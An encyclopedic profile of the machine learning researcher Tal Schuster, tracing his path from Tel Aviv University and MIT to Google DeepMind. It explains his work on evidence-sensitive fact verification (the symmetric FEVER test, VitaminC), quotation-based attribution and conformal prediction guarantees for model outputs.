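# Tal Schuster: Research Career from MIT to Google DeepMind

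## From Tel Aviv and MIT to Google DeepMind

Tal Schuster is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Most of Schuster's papers are in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. Three ideas recur in them: a verdict on a claim should depend on the evidence, a model's output can come with a statistical guarantee, and a model can use less computation on easy inputs. The bibliography database csauthors lists at least 40 papers between 2017 and 2025. Almost all have several authors, and Schuster led some and had a smaller part in others.

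### Education

Schuster earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, then a master's in computer science at Tel Aviv University, advised by Lior Wolf. Schuster's earliest paper on record, *Optical Flow Requires Multiple Strategies (but Only One Network)* (2017), is on a computer vision problem, estimating how the points of an image move from one frame to the next.

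Schuster then did a doctorate under Regina Barzilay at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), as a member of its NLP group and of Learn to Cure, a group working on medical applications. Nearly all of Schuster's papers from 2019 on are about language.

### Basic concepts

A *language model* is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so in the standard setup a 200-token answer takes 200 rounds of computation.

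Nearly all current language models are *Transformers*. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which revises one vector (a list of numbers) per token. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and then a feedforward step transforms each vector separately. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), Schuster, Fisch and colleagues write *d* for the vector that a layer outputs. After the last layer, the model multiplies *d* by a learned matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with *p* = softmax(*Wd*). Softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The model normally runs every layer for each new token, even when the token is easy to predict, such as the end of a stock phrase.

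A *classifier* chooses from a fixed set of labels instead of writing text. *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard kind of classifier, which adds one extra token to the input. A small network turns that token's vector, which represents the whole input, into a probability for each label.

A *confidence score* is a number that should be high when a prediction is likely to be right. The easiest to compute is the probability of the top label. Another is the gap between the two highest probabilities. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first score is 0.7 and the second is 0.5. Both can be misleading, because a model may assign a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Methods for correcting this often leave part of the mismatch, as Schuster and colleagues pointed out in 2021.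 Much of Schuster's work studies what guarantees are still possible with an imperfect score.

*Fact verification* means deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. *Natural language inference* (NLI) means deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both tasks assign one of three labels to a pair of texts, so researchers often try a model built for one task on the other. If the claim is that a town has more than 10,000 residents, a passage that puts the population at 10,400 supports it, one that puts it at 9,800 refutes it, and one about the railway station does not settle it. The label describes how the passage relates to the claim, so "supports" can be the correct label for a false claim if the passage is wrong.

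### The thesis

Schuster's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Efficient Deep Learning for Misinformation Prevention* (Schuster, 2021), brings this work together. It starts from what a fact verification system would need in practice. The system has to search a very large body of text with a manageable amount of computation, and detect when an edit to the evidence changes the verdict. These requirements conflict because the easy way to save computation is to examine the text less closely. The thesis devotes one part to each requirement.

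The first part is about robustness. Large datasets have quirks of wording that let a model guess the label without comparing the two texts, and Schuster presents ways to find and measure these quirks. To counter them, he uses contrastive evidence, which consists of two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports the claim. A model that ignores the evidence will give the same answer for both passages and so get one wrong. Schuster creates these pairs with an automatic pipeline that rewrites refuting evidence until it agrees with the claim, and with a semi-automated procedure that takes pairs from Wikipedia's revision history.

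The second part addresses the computation needed to find evidence and classify the claim. The system adjusts how much computation it uses for each input, and the user sets how much accuracy may drop. To keep the loss within that limit, Schuster extends conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's scores to build a set of answers containing a correct one with a chosen probability. Schuster presents the methods as general, not specific to fact verification, and the same approach of controlling accuracy while limiting computation soon reappears in papers unrelated to misinformation.

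Barzilay co-authored most of the research. Darsh Shah was second author of *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which addressed the dataset quirks. Shah also worked with Roei Schuster, Tal Schuster and Barzilay on a 2020 study of whether writing style reveals machine-generated fake news. Adam Fisch, then also at MIT, is the most frequent collaborator across the later themes. He worked on the 2021 dataset of Wikipedia revisions, shared first authorship of the 2021 paper on faster Transformers, and later co-wrote several papers on statistical guarantees. Tommi Jaakkola, also of CSAIL, co-authored that Transformer paper and later work on guarantees for generated text.

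### Google Research and Google DeepMind

Schuster submitted the thesis on 21 September 2021. The 2021 Transformer paper still lists all four authors at MIT. *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in November of that year, is the earliest paper found that lists Schuster at Google Research. Schuster therefore probably started there in the autumn of 2021. This is not quite proof, because a footnote about one co-author's later change of employer suggests that the authors updated the affiliations after the paper first appeared. A paper from February 2022 also lists Schuster at Google Research.

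Two colleagues, Yi Tay and Donald Metzler, recur in these first Google papers. *ExT5* examined the effect of adding many labelled tasks to a model's initial training, alongside the usual exercise of filling gaps in raw text. Aribandi and colleagues gathered 107 tasks with 18 million examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, the model scored 79.9 with all the tasks and 76.1 with none. It scored only 76.4 with a selection of 48 tasks, which the researchers had picked because those task families seemed to help others. NLI was one of the selected families.

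*Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, February 2022) proposed a search engine built from a single Transformer. Ordinary systems keep an index outside the model and look up the documents that best match a query. The team instead trained the model to output a document's identifier when given either the document's text or a question the document answers, so that it could respond to a query with the identifier directly. On the smallest collection, of 10,000 documents, a base-sized model ranked the right document first for 33.9% of queries, compared with 12.4% for a dual encoder, a standard system that compares vectors for queries and documents. The largest collection had 320,000 documents, which is small for web search, and the team left larger ones to future work. Tay and Vinh Tran led the project, and Schuster was one of 13 authors.

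Schuster's part was also limited in UL2, a general-purpose language model that Tay led with Mostafa Dehghani. *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) credits Schuster with contributions to data and infrastructure and gives Google Brain, a Google research team, as the affiliation. The model trains on a mixture of three exercises rather than one chosen to suit the eventual task. It restores short gaps in a text, restores very long or very frequent gaps, and continues a text from its opening. A marker in the input identifies the exercise, and users can later add the same marker to switch the model into the matching mode. With 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), UL2 beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the SuperGLUE benchmark when neither had seen examples of the tasks.

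*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (July 2022) is closer to the thesis. It lets a language model skip its upper layers on easy tokens. Schuster, at Google, and Fisch, still at MIT, led the work together, and Tay and Metzler were among the co-authors. Metzler has remained a regular co-author on subjects including question answering and NLI, up to a 2025 paper on multilingual models. Sangmin Bae, from outside Google, worked with Schuster and Fisch on *Block Transformer* (2024), which redesigns the Transformer to generate text faster. Its first author is Namgyu Ho.

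Schuster also worked on a tutorial about estimating uncertainty in NLP for the 2022 COLING conference. In 2023, Schuster helped organise a workshop on simple and efficient NLP and served as an area chair, organising paper reviews, for the NeurIPS and EMNLP conferences.

Schuster's move to Google DeepMind is harder to date than the start at Google. An older version of the company's profile page, Google Research's *Tal Schuster*, gives the title "Staff Research Scientist at Google AI" and lists a 2024 conference paper that had yet to appear. The newer version gives "Research Scientist at Google DeepMind", so the listed title changed after early 2024. The job may have changed sooner, since such pages can lag. Schuster's personal website, where the newest papers are from 2023, still lists Google Research. On the social network Bluesky, where the available posts date from November 2024 to March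 2025, Schuster describes the job as "working on Gemini and Adaptive Compute LLMs". Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, LLM stands for large language model, and adaptive compute means varying the amount of computation with the difficulty of the input. A brief web and news search found no newer position in 2026.

### Work outside the main themes

One of Schuster's first language papers at MIT was on word embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent words. In newer models a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, which makes it hard to align vectors across languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings* (Schuster, Ram and colleagues, 2019) builds a fixed version of each language's vectors, matches these across languages, and applies the same mapping to the changing vectors. The method was tested on parsing, which means working out which words in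 a sentence depend on which, in languages for which the parser had few or no labelled examples. Across six languages, it beat the previous best by an average of 6.8 points on the standard accuracy score.

Schuster also contributed to *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), a security study of word embeddings, the vectors a model learns from a large collection of text to represent words. The study showed that someone who can tamper with the text can influence the meanings these vectors represent. Schuster's work on program synthesis, the automatic writing of code, includes *Programming Puzzles* (2021), which appeared in the benchmarks track of NeurIPS.

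The medical papers are mostly about extracting facts from doctors' notes. A 2020 paper that Schuster co-authored combined hand-written rules with machine learning to extract information from prostate pathology reports from several institutions. *SDOH-NLI* (Lelkes, Loreaux and colleagues, 2023), with Schuster as third author, applied NLI to clinical notes. Its dataset pairs snippets about a patient's social history with statements about social factors that affect health, and human raters marked whether each statement follows from the snippet. The researchers found the dataset harder in some ways than the usual NLI datasets, in which the two texts of a pair are not written independently.

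Schuster has said little in public about the dangers of AI. In the thesis abstract, Schuster warns that deep learning models "introduce new threats" by creating or promoting misinformation, and in 2019 Schuster spoke to the press about research on fake news. The available Bluesky posts are about model releases, research and conference plans, and none is about AI safety, risk or governance.

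## Checking claims against evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues asked whether models trained on FEVER, a large 2018 dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, use that evidence. They trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. The leading system that was given the evidence was only about 8 percentage points more accurate.

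The explanation lies in how people wrote the claims. FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering existing ones, and they often reached for a negation. To find the tell-tale phrases, the team scored each phrase *w* and label *l* with local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor in front keeps rare phrases from ranking highest. For the label "refutes", the top phrase was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences carried that label, as did 90% of the occurrences of "yet to". Both phrases were just as skewed toward that label in the evaluation data, so a model that had learned these associations still scored well.

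BERT might also have learned some of the facts from Wikipedia during its initial training. To estimate how much this matters, the team trained an older claim-only model once with word vectors that carry some knowledge of the world and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the first and 54.1% with the second, so most of the effect comes from wording.

A model that judges the claim alone cannot change its verdict when the facts change. MIT News' *Better fact-checking for fake news* gives the example of the actress Olivia Colman, who had never won an Oscar until 2019. The problem also appears in datasets newer than FEVER. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four of these in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, a claim-only model had the highest accuracy (61.8%), ahead of two leading fact-checking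 systems that retrieve evidence. This was partly because irrelevant retrieved passages misled the systems that used them.

### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues built a test on which the claim by itself is useless. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stand in the same relation but express the opposite fact. Crossing the two pairs gives four combinations. One FEVER claim denies that the basketball player Magic Johnson played for the Lakers (the table shortens the evidence):

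| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Refutes |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He only ever played for the Giants. | Refutes |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He only ever played for the Giants. | Supports |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Supports |

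Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. The phrase "did not" therefore no longer predicts the label, and a model that reads only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than chance. The full set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 original FEVER pairs.

BERT, this time trained with the evidence, scored 86.2% on FEVER's own "supports" and "refutes" cases and 58.3% on the newly written pairs. Two other models fell by similar amounts. Badly written pairs probably didn't cause the drop, since two people who labelled a sample of 285 agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. The fictional evidence, which makes up half the total, is a more serious concern, because it may have conflicted with a model's stored knowledge about Magic Johnson, for example. This probably explains little of the result, because ESIM, which has much less stored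 knowledge than BERT, fell about as far (from 80.8% to 55.9%).

Writing a symmetric training set by hand would have cost too much, so the team changed how much each existing example counts. Example *i* gets the weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. The bias of a phrase *w* towards a label *c* is then a share of the total weight:

*b*(*w*, *c*) = (weight of claims that contain *w* and have label *c*) / (weight of all claims that contain *w*)

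Suppose that "did not" occurs in ten claims, eight labelled "refutes" and one with each of the other labels. With equal weights its bias towards "refutes" is 0.8. If the two exceptions each get a weight of 8, the bias falls to 8/24, or one third, and the phrase no longer favours any label. One example contains many phrases, however, so the method has to choose all the weights together. It minimises

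Σ_w max_c *b*(*w*, *c*) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term sums each phrase's worst bias, and the second discourages extreme weights. Training then minimises Σᵢ (1 + αᵢ)*L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ is the model's ordinary error on example *i*. On the real data, the share of "refutes" among claims containing "did not" fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

Reweighting raised BERT from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs and lowered it from 86.2% to 84.6% on the original data. Some loss is expected, since the give-away phrases help on FEVER itself. ESIM gained about as much on the new pairs and lost almost 5 points on the original data. MIT News wrote that the algorithm beat earlier ones "across all metrics", which is inconsistent with these figures. The gain is also small, since 61.6% is much closer to chance than to the score on FEVER.

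Another group, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), soon did better with a *product of experts*, described in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. They trained a claim-only model alongside the main one, multiplied the two models' probabilities for each label, and trained the main model on the error of the product. When the claim alone gives the label away, the product is already right, so the main model learns mostly from examples where the claim is not enough. They discarded the claim-only model after training. The main model scored 66.25% on the symmetric test and 86.46% on the original data, where ordinary training scored slightly lower. Unlike reweighting, the method needs no list of phrases, because the claim-only model can pick up any pattern in the claims.

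### Writing style and truth

The second 2019 project dealt with a different shortcut, stylometry. Researchers had proposed this statistical study of writing style as a defence against machine-generated fake news. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019; journal publication 2020) separated the question of whether a machine wrote a text from the question of whether the text is true, which such detectors tend to merge.

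The detector recognised news articles containing machine-written text about 95% of the time, even when the machine had contributed only one sentence. It was much less accurate at separating true machine-written text from false. Given articles with short machine-written additions that people had labelled true or false, it told the two apart 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. The 71% overstates the detector's ability, because false additions tended to be longer, and accuracy dropped to 62% on short ones. People tend to write differently when they lie, but a language model writes in the same style whether its text is true or false.

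Two volunteers tried the same task on about 100 examples. The one who saw only the text had an F1 score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71 (F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" labels that are correct). The other, who could look things up, scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it fits the study's other results, which support checking statements by comparing them with a source.

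Schuster told MIT News in 2019 that "the most intrinsic 'fake news' characteristic is factual falseness", whether or not a machine wrote the text. Schuster added that text generators have no agenda of their own and that users decide what to do with them. Barzilay told the news site Axios, in *Machine learning can't flag false news, new studies show*, that researchers who set themselves "an easy target" can hit it without getting closer to separating false news from real news.

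### VitaminC

The symmetric set was too small for training. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) found a large amount of contrastive evidence in Wikipedia's edit history, which keeps the old and new versions of sentences whose facts editors had changed.

They collected about 200 million revisions, mostly of popular articles and the articles these link to. Most edits fix grammar or formatting, so a classifier first picked out some 305,000 edited sentences that looked factual, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each of these, writers composed two claims where possible, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one for which the reverse is true. For example, a revision from early 2020 changed the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. A writer composed the claim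 that there had been more than 400, which the old sentence refutes and the new one supports. The writer deliberately avoided the exact figure so that a model couldn't just look for the number in the passage instead of making the comparison.

This gave 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Real edits mostly concern things that change often, such as counts, so the team added 163,180 pairs by rewriting FEVER evidence in the same way as for the symmetric set.

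A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of contrastive cases, where a change in the evidence should have changed the verdict. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. It also raised a larger model's accuracy from 72.6% to 82.5% on adversarial claims, which other researchers had written to fool FEVER-trained models.

The larger model made that last gain when trained on VitaminC alone, which lowered its FEVER score from 96% to 76%. Training on both datasets is a better compromise, since it kept 8 of the 10 points and lowered the FEVER score by less than half a point. To test whether the improvement came simply from having more data, the team fixed the training set at 100,000 examples and varied the mixture. The adversarial scores rose with VitaminC's share. The dataset is still in use in *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system trained on VitaminC and tested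 on FEVER.

### Generated text that readers can check

At Google, Schuster turned to claims that a language model writes in its answers and a reader has to check. *Attribution* means linking each part of a generated text to the source passage that supports it. It usually takes the form of a citation after each sentence, but the reader may have to search a whole document for the relevant line, and the citation may be wrong.

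In *SEMQA* (2023), Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues proposed answers that copy facts word for word from the sources and use free text only to join them. For example, a model asked when "I'll Be Home for Christmas" came out would copy the title, "Bing Crosby" and "1943" from a passage, mark each as a quotation from that passage, and add "was originally released by" itself. The accompanying dataset, QuoteSum, has 4,009 human-written answers of this kind to 1,376 questions.

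The format also simplifies scoring, because no second language model has to judge the answer. For each source, a program compares the words the model quoted with those a human writer quoted, and averages the results into a score called Sem-F1. A second score, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the whole text resembles a human answer. The overall score is the square root of their product, so a model has to do reasonably well on both. The best model trained on QuoteSum scored 78.6. The best model given only five examples scored 66.2, and it often lost points by copying facts without marking them as quotations.

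In a user study, raters got through these answers more than twice as fast per word as freely written answers with citations. They also rated these answers more correct, though slightly less fluent. The per-word measure slightly overstates the speed advantage because these answers were longer. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can quote a source out of context or quote a source that is wrong. Quotation helps readers find errors but doesn't limit how often they occur. Schuster's work on statistical guarantees aims to set such a limit.

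Later papers have adopted the format, including *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which adds a dataset on aeronautics and space. Choosing enough quotations is still hard for recent models. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical questions, the quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1% when another model searched everything Claude had read for the missing evidence. The sources therefore supported most of the claims, but a reader could not have confirmed this from the quotes.

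Word-for-word copying works better for short facts than for summaries, which have to condense. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a Bar-Ilan University project with Schuster as a co-author, keeps the precise links to sources without requiring the model to copy their wording. The model selects relevant snippets from the sources, groups them by planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The snippets serve as the citation, so the model doesn't need to find one afterwards.

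The team measured how long people took to decide whether the cited text fully supported an answer or summary. The comparison was with a method that cites whole documents:

| Task | Checking time, whole documents | Checking time, snippets | Sentences fully supported, whole documents | Sentences fully supported, snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising several documents | 47 seconds | 22 seconds | 89.3% | 79.9% |
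| Answering questions at length | 59 seconds | 35 seconds | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Checking was faster in both tasks, but in summaries the short citations more often left something out. About 42% of the 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported had partial support. The missing detail was usually in the same source sentence or the next one, so a reader could often find it by looking slightly further. The method is slower than ordinary generation because it calls the model several times.

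### When claim and evidence concern different things

Slobodkin and colleagues also scored citations automatically, using an NLI model to decide whether the cited text supports each sentence. Such checks are common, and any faults in the NLI model affect their results. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya et al., 2025), which Schuster co-authored, examines one of these faults.

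People who label natural language inference (NLI) data usually assume that both texts describe the same situation, an assumption called *reference determinacy*. In one well-known dataset, the first text describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labeled this a contradiction, but the texts contradict each other only if they are about the same drive. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), an earlier dataset that Schuster worked on, dropped the assumption and left raters to judge from the documents. The assumption is risky in fact verification because a search engine returns many passages about something else.

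To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues took claims from FEVER and VitaminC and retrieved Wikipedia sentences from pages other than the correct one. They kept the cases that an NLI model had classified as support or contradiction, and labelled 1,143 of them by hand. In 905 of these, the sentence was irrelevant to the claim. For example, the model classified a sentence about possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place as contradicting the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal. In another 135 cases, the answer depended on an unclear reference, such as who "he" was.

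They then trained a new model on five datasets, including VitaminC, and ran it on these pairs. It found 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of the contradictions it reported were real. The sample consists of cases that had already fooled one model, so error rates on ordinary passages should be lower. A model trained on VitaminC alone did little better, at 20%. This is understandable, since both versions of a revised sentence concern the subject of the claim, so the training data contains few passages about anything else.

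Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model given eight examples, reported contradictions less readily. Of those it reported, 37% were real, but it found only 59% of the real ones. The team also tried removing training pairs labelled "supports" or "contradicts" that had hardly any words in common, on the theory that annotators had merely assumed they were about the same subject. This raised the share of irrelevant sentences correctly recognised from 54% to 69%, but the share of reported contradictions that were real rose only from 16% to 20%.

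### Current language models

Newer models learn far more facts in training than BERT did, so the evidence they are given more often conflicts with what they learned. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six language models on 3,629 questions about news events. They first asked each question without a passage, to see what the model had already learned, and then with a passage that argued for a false answer.

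When asked about events from before their training ended and told to use both the passage and their own knowledge, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 43% of the time and o4-mini 34%. Three other models did so about 80% of the time. For later events, about which the models had little information, the rates ranged from 72% to 94%. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

The results depended heavily on the instructions. When Lai and Huang told the models to check the passage's reliability but still base their answers on it, GPT-5.1's rate for the earlier events rose from 43% to 75% and o4-mini's from 34% to 87%. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer. Warning the models that the passage might mislead and telling them to put their own knowledge first restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost in this way,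 with almost no loss on true passages.

Following the passage is correct in VitaminC but an error in this test, because a fact verification model has to determine what a given passage implies, while someone who asks a question wants the true answer. A system that does both needs to keep the two judgements separate and handle sources that disagree. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models handled such disagreement poorly and tended to favour whichever evidence came first.

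Language models can also rely on memory when the task forbids it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge a claim and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this several times. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". Many kept their verdict and cited something irrelevant. For example, Llama 3 still supported a claim about where the band Queen formed after the sentence containing that information was deleted. This is consistent with Lai and Huang's results if models tend to accept a passage that contradicts their memory, but rely on memory when the passage doesn't address the claim.

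Deng and colleagues propose a remedy close to contrastive evidence. They train on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the normal label, and once without the evidence and with the label "not enough information". On four datasets, this made verdicts depend more on the evidence than ordinary training did. The "not enough information" label is only correct if all the evidence has been deleted, and datasets such as FEVER often mark just one of several sufficient sentences. The team therefore had three other language models search each passage for further evidence, and also deleted the sentences that a majority picked out.

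## Statistical guarantees for model outputs

The guarantees in Schuster's work build on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers instead of a single one and doesn't change the model. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s, and Schuster and Adam Fisch started adapting it to language tasks while at MIT.

### Split conformal prediction

The split version keeps some labelled examples out of training as a calibration set. Suppose there are *n* of them, each with an input *Xᵢ* and a correct answer *Yᵢ*, and the user accepts an error rate of α. The procedure has three steps:

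1. Score each calibration example. The score should be high when the model considers the correct answer unlikely. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to *Yᵢ*.
2. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input, score every possible answer and put those at or below the threshold into the set *C*.

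The guarantee is that

P(*Y*ₙ₊₁ ∈ *C*(*X*ₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α

where *X*ₙ₊₁ is the new input and *Y*ₙ₊₁ its correct answer.

With 99 calibration examples and an error limit of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, so the sets for 9 of the calibration examples would miss the correct answer. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, the set contains the first two. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that one.

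The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 (ignoring ties). The set contains the correct answer if its score is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90/100. The rule allows only 9 misses in calibration because the new example might be the tenth miss. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model also reaches 90%, but with larger sets.

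### Smaller sets

Large prediction sets are the main practical problem, and Fisch and Schuster wrote three papers about it with Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020), on which Fisch and Schuster were equal first authors, considers tasks with several correct answers. One such task is finding evidence for a claim. For example, the Wikipedia articles on Apollo 11, Michael Collins and a 2019 film each provide enough evidence that Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. Ordinary conformal prediction tries to include the particular article the annotator recorded, which requires a loose threshold.

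The team instead counted a set as correct if it contained any acceptable answer. In calibration, each example's score is then the lowest score among its acceptable answers. This lowers the threshold, so fewer wrong answers get into the set.

The same paper saves computation with a cascade. A fast model scores all the candidates and discards the lowest-scoring ones, and a stronger model scores only the rest. For FEVER claims, the fast model matches keywords and the stronger one is a neural network. Each round could discard a correct answer by mistake, so each needs a stricter error limit than a single round would. With the simplest correction and an overall limit of 10%, each of two models may wrongly discard a correct answer at most 5% of the time.

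The table gives average set sizes for a target of 90%. The last column compares the number of scores the cascade computed with the number needed without discarding.

| Task | Ordinary sets | Any correct answer counts | With cascade | Scores computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 1,245.7 | 198.0 | 235.1 | 59% |
| Finding evidence for FEVER claims | 13.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 73% |
| Screening molecules for drugs | 429.8 | 84.1 | 147.8 | 84% |

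Most of the improvement comes from accepting any correct answer. The ordinary sets were needlessly large, since they contained an acceptable answer 98% or 99% of the time. The cascade's effect varies more. In drug screening, it saved little and made the sets much larger. But the last column probably understates the savings, because it counts all scores equally, regardless of how much computation each takes.

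*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses similar tasks to learn the threshold for including an answer when a task has very few labelled examples. With 16 examples per class and a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction would set that threshold at the 17th score (17 × 0.95, rounded up), but there are only 16 scores. It therefore returned all ten options in a test of classifying how two names in a sentence are related, while the new method returned 1.65 on average.

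*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the number of wrong answers in the set, for uses such as drug screening, where each wrong candidate leads to a wasted laboratory test. A method with a 90% coverage guarantee found 97.2% of the suitable molecules but also returned an average of 63.6 unsuitable ones. Limiting the unsuitable ones to an average of five reduced the share of suitable molecules found to 36.1%.

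### Conformal Risk Control

The method described so far treats an answer set as either right or wrong, but many errors are a matter of degree. A program that marks tumours in medical images, for example, may miss 2% of a tumour or 60% of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which Fisch and Schuster wrote with Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and Lihua Lei, extended the method to such errors.

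Their method chooses a setting λ, where a larger λ means more cautious output, such as a larger set. It takes the smallest λ that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R̂*ₙ(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of calibration examples, and *R̂*ₙ(λ) is the average loss on them at setting λ. The loss measures how bad an output is, and *B* is its highest possible value. α is the user's limit on the expected loss for a new example. The term *B*/(*n* + 1) accounts for the new example by assuming its loss is *B*.

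To recover the earlier example, let the loss be 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so that *B* = 1. If the sets miss *m* of the 99 calibration examples, the average loss is *m*/99 and the left-hand side becomes

99/100 · *m*/99 + 1/100 = (*m* + 1)/100

This is at most 0.1 when *m* is at most 9. The smallest threshold with no more than 9 misses is again the 90th smallest score.

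The rule requires a *monotone* loss, one that never rises as λ increases. Suppose the new example's loss were known, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 examples is at most α. Any of these examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at λ′ is also at most α. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the rule uses the worst possible value in its place, which leads to either λ′ or a larger, more cautious setting. The limit still holds there if the loss is monotone, but it may fail if a larger λ can raise the loss.

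The share of wrong answers in a set is a loss of this kind, because enlarging the set may add mostly wrong answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a loss for which the rule fails almost completely, with an expected loss close to *B* whatever limit the user chose. They fix this by giving each example the highest loss it has at the current setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but if the loss varies a lot, the output becomes too cautious to be useful.

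They tested the method on question answering, among other tasks. The loss was one minus the best word overlap between any answer in the set and any reference answer, and the limit on the average loss was 0.3. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 2,500 calibration examples, the average loss was 0.2996, so the method met the limit with almost no unnecessary caution. The loss exceeded 0.3 in some splits, which is consistent with a guarantee about the average.

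Two later papers deal with losses that are not monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the remedy above with one that adjusts only the average loss. Adjusting the average inflates the loss less, but the guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts and finds that the essential condition is stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example changes the result little. A monotone loss ensures stability, but other losses can have it too.

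### Conformal Language Modeling

Split conformal prediction scores every possible answer, which is impossible for free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore build the set by sampling. Victor Quach and Fisch contributed equally, and Schuster was the third author. For each prompt, the method repeats these steps:

1. Sample an answer from the language model.
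2. Reject it if its quality score is below λ₂, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set (similarity above λ₁). Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached λ₃, or after 20 samples.

In the experiments, the quality score was the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length. The similarity score was ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap also used in SEMQA. The team tried the best quality score in the set, the sum of the scores, and the number of answers as measures of the set's confidence.

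A stopping rule can give a guarantee because drawing more samples makes an acceptable one more likely. For example, if each sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would include an acceptable one at least 90% of the time, because the chance that all seven are unacceptable is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. In practice, the chance that a sample is acceptable is unknown and varies between prompts, so the three thresholds have to be set using calibration data.

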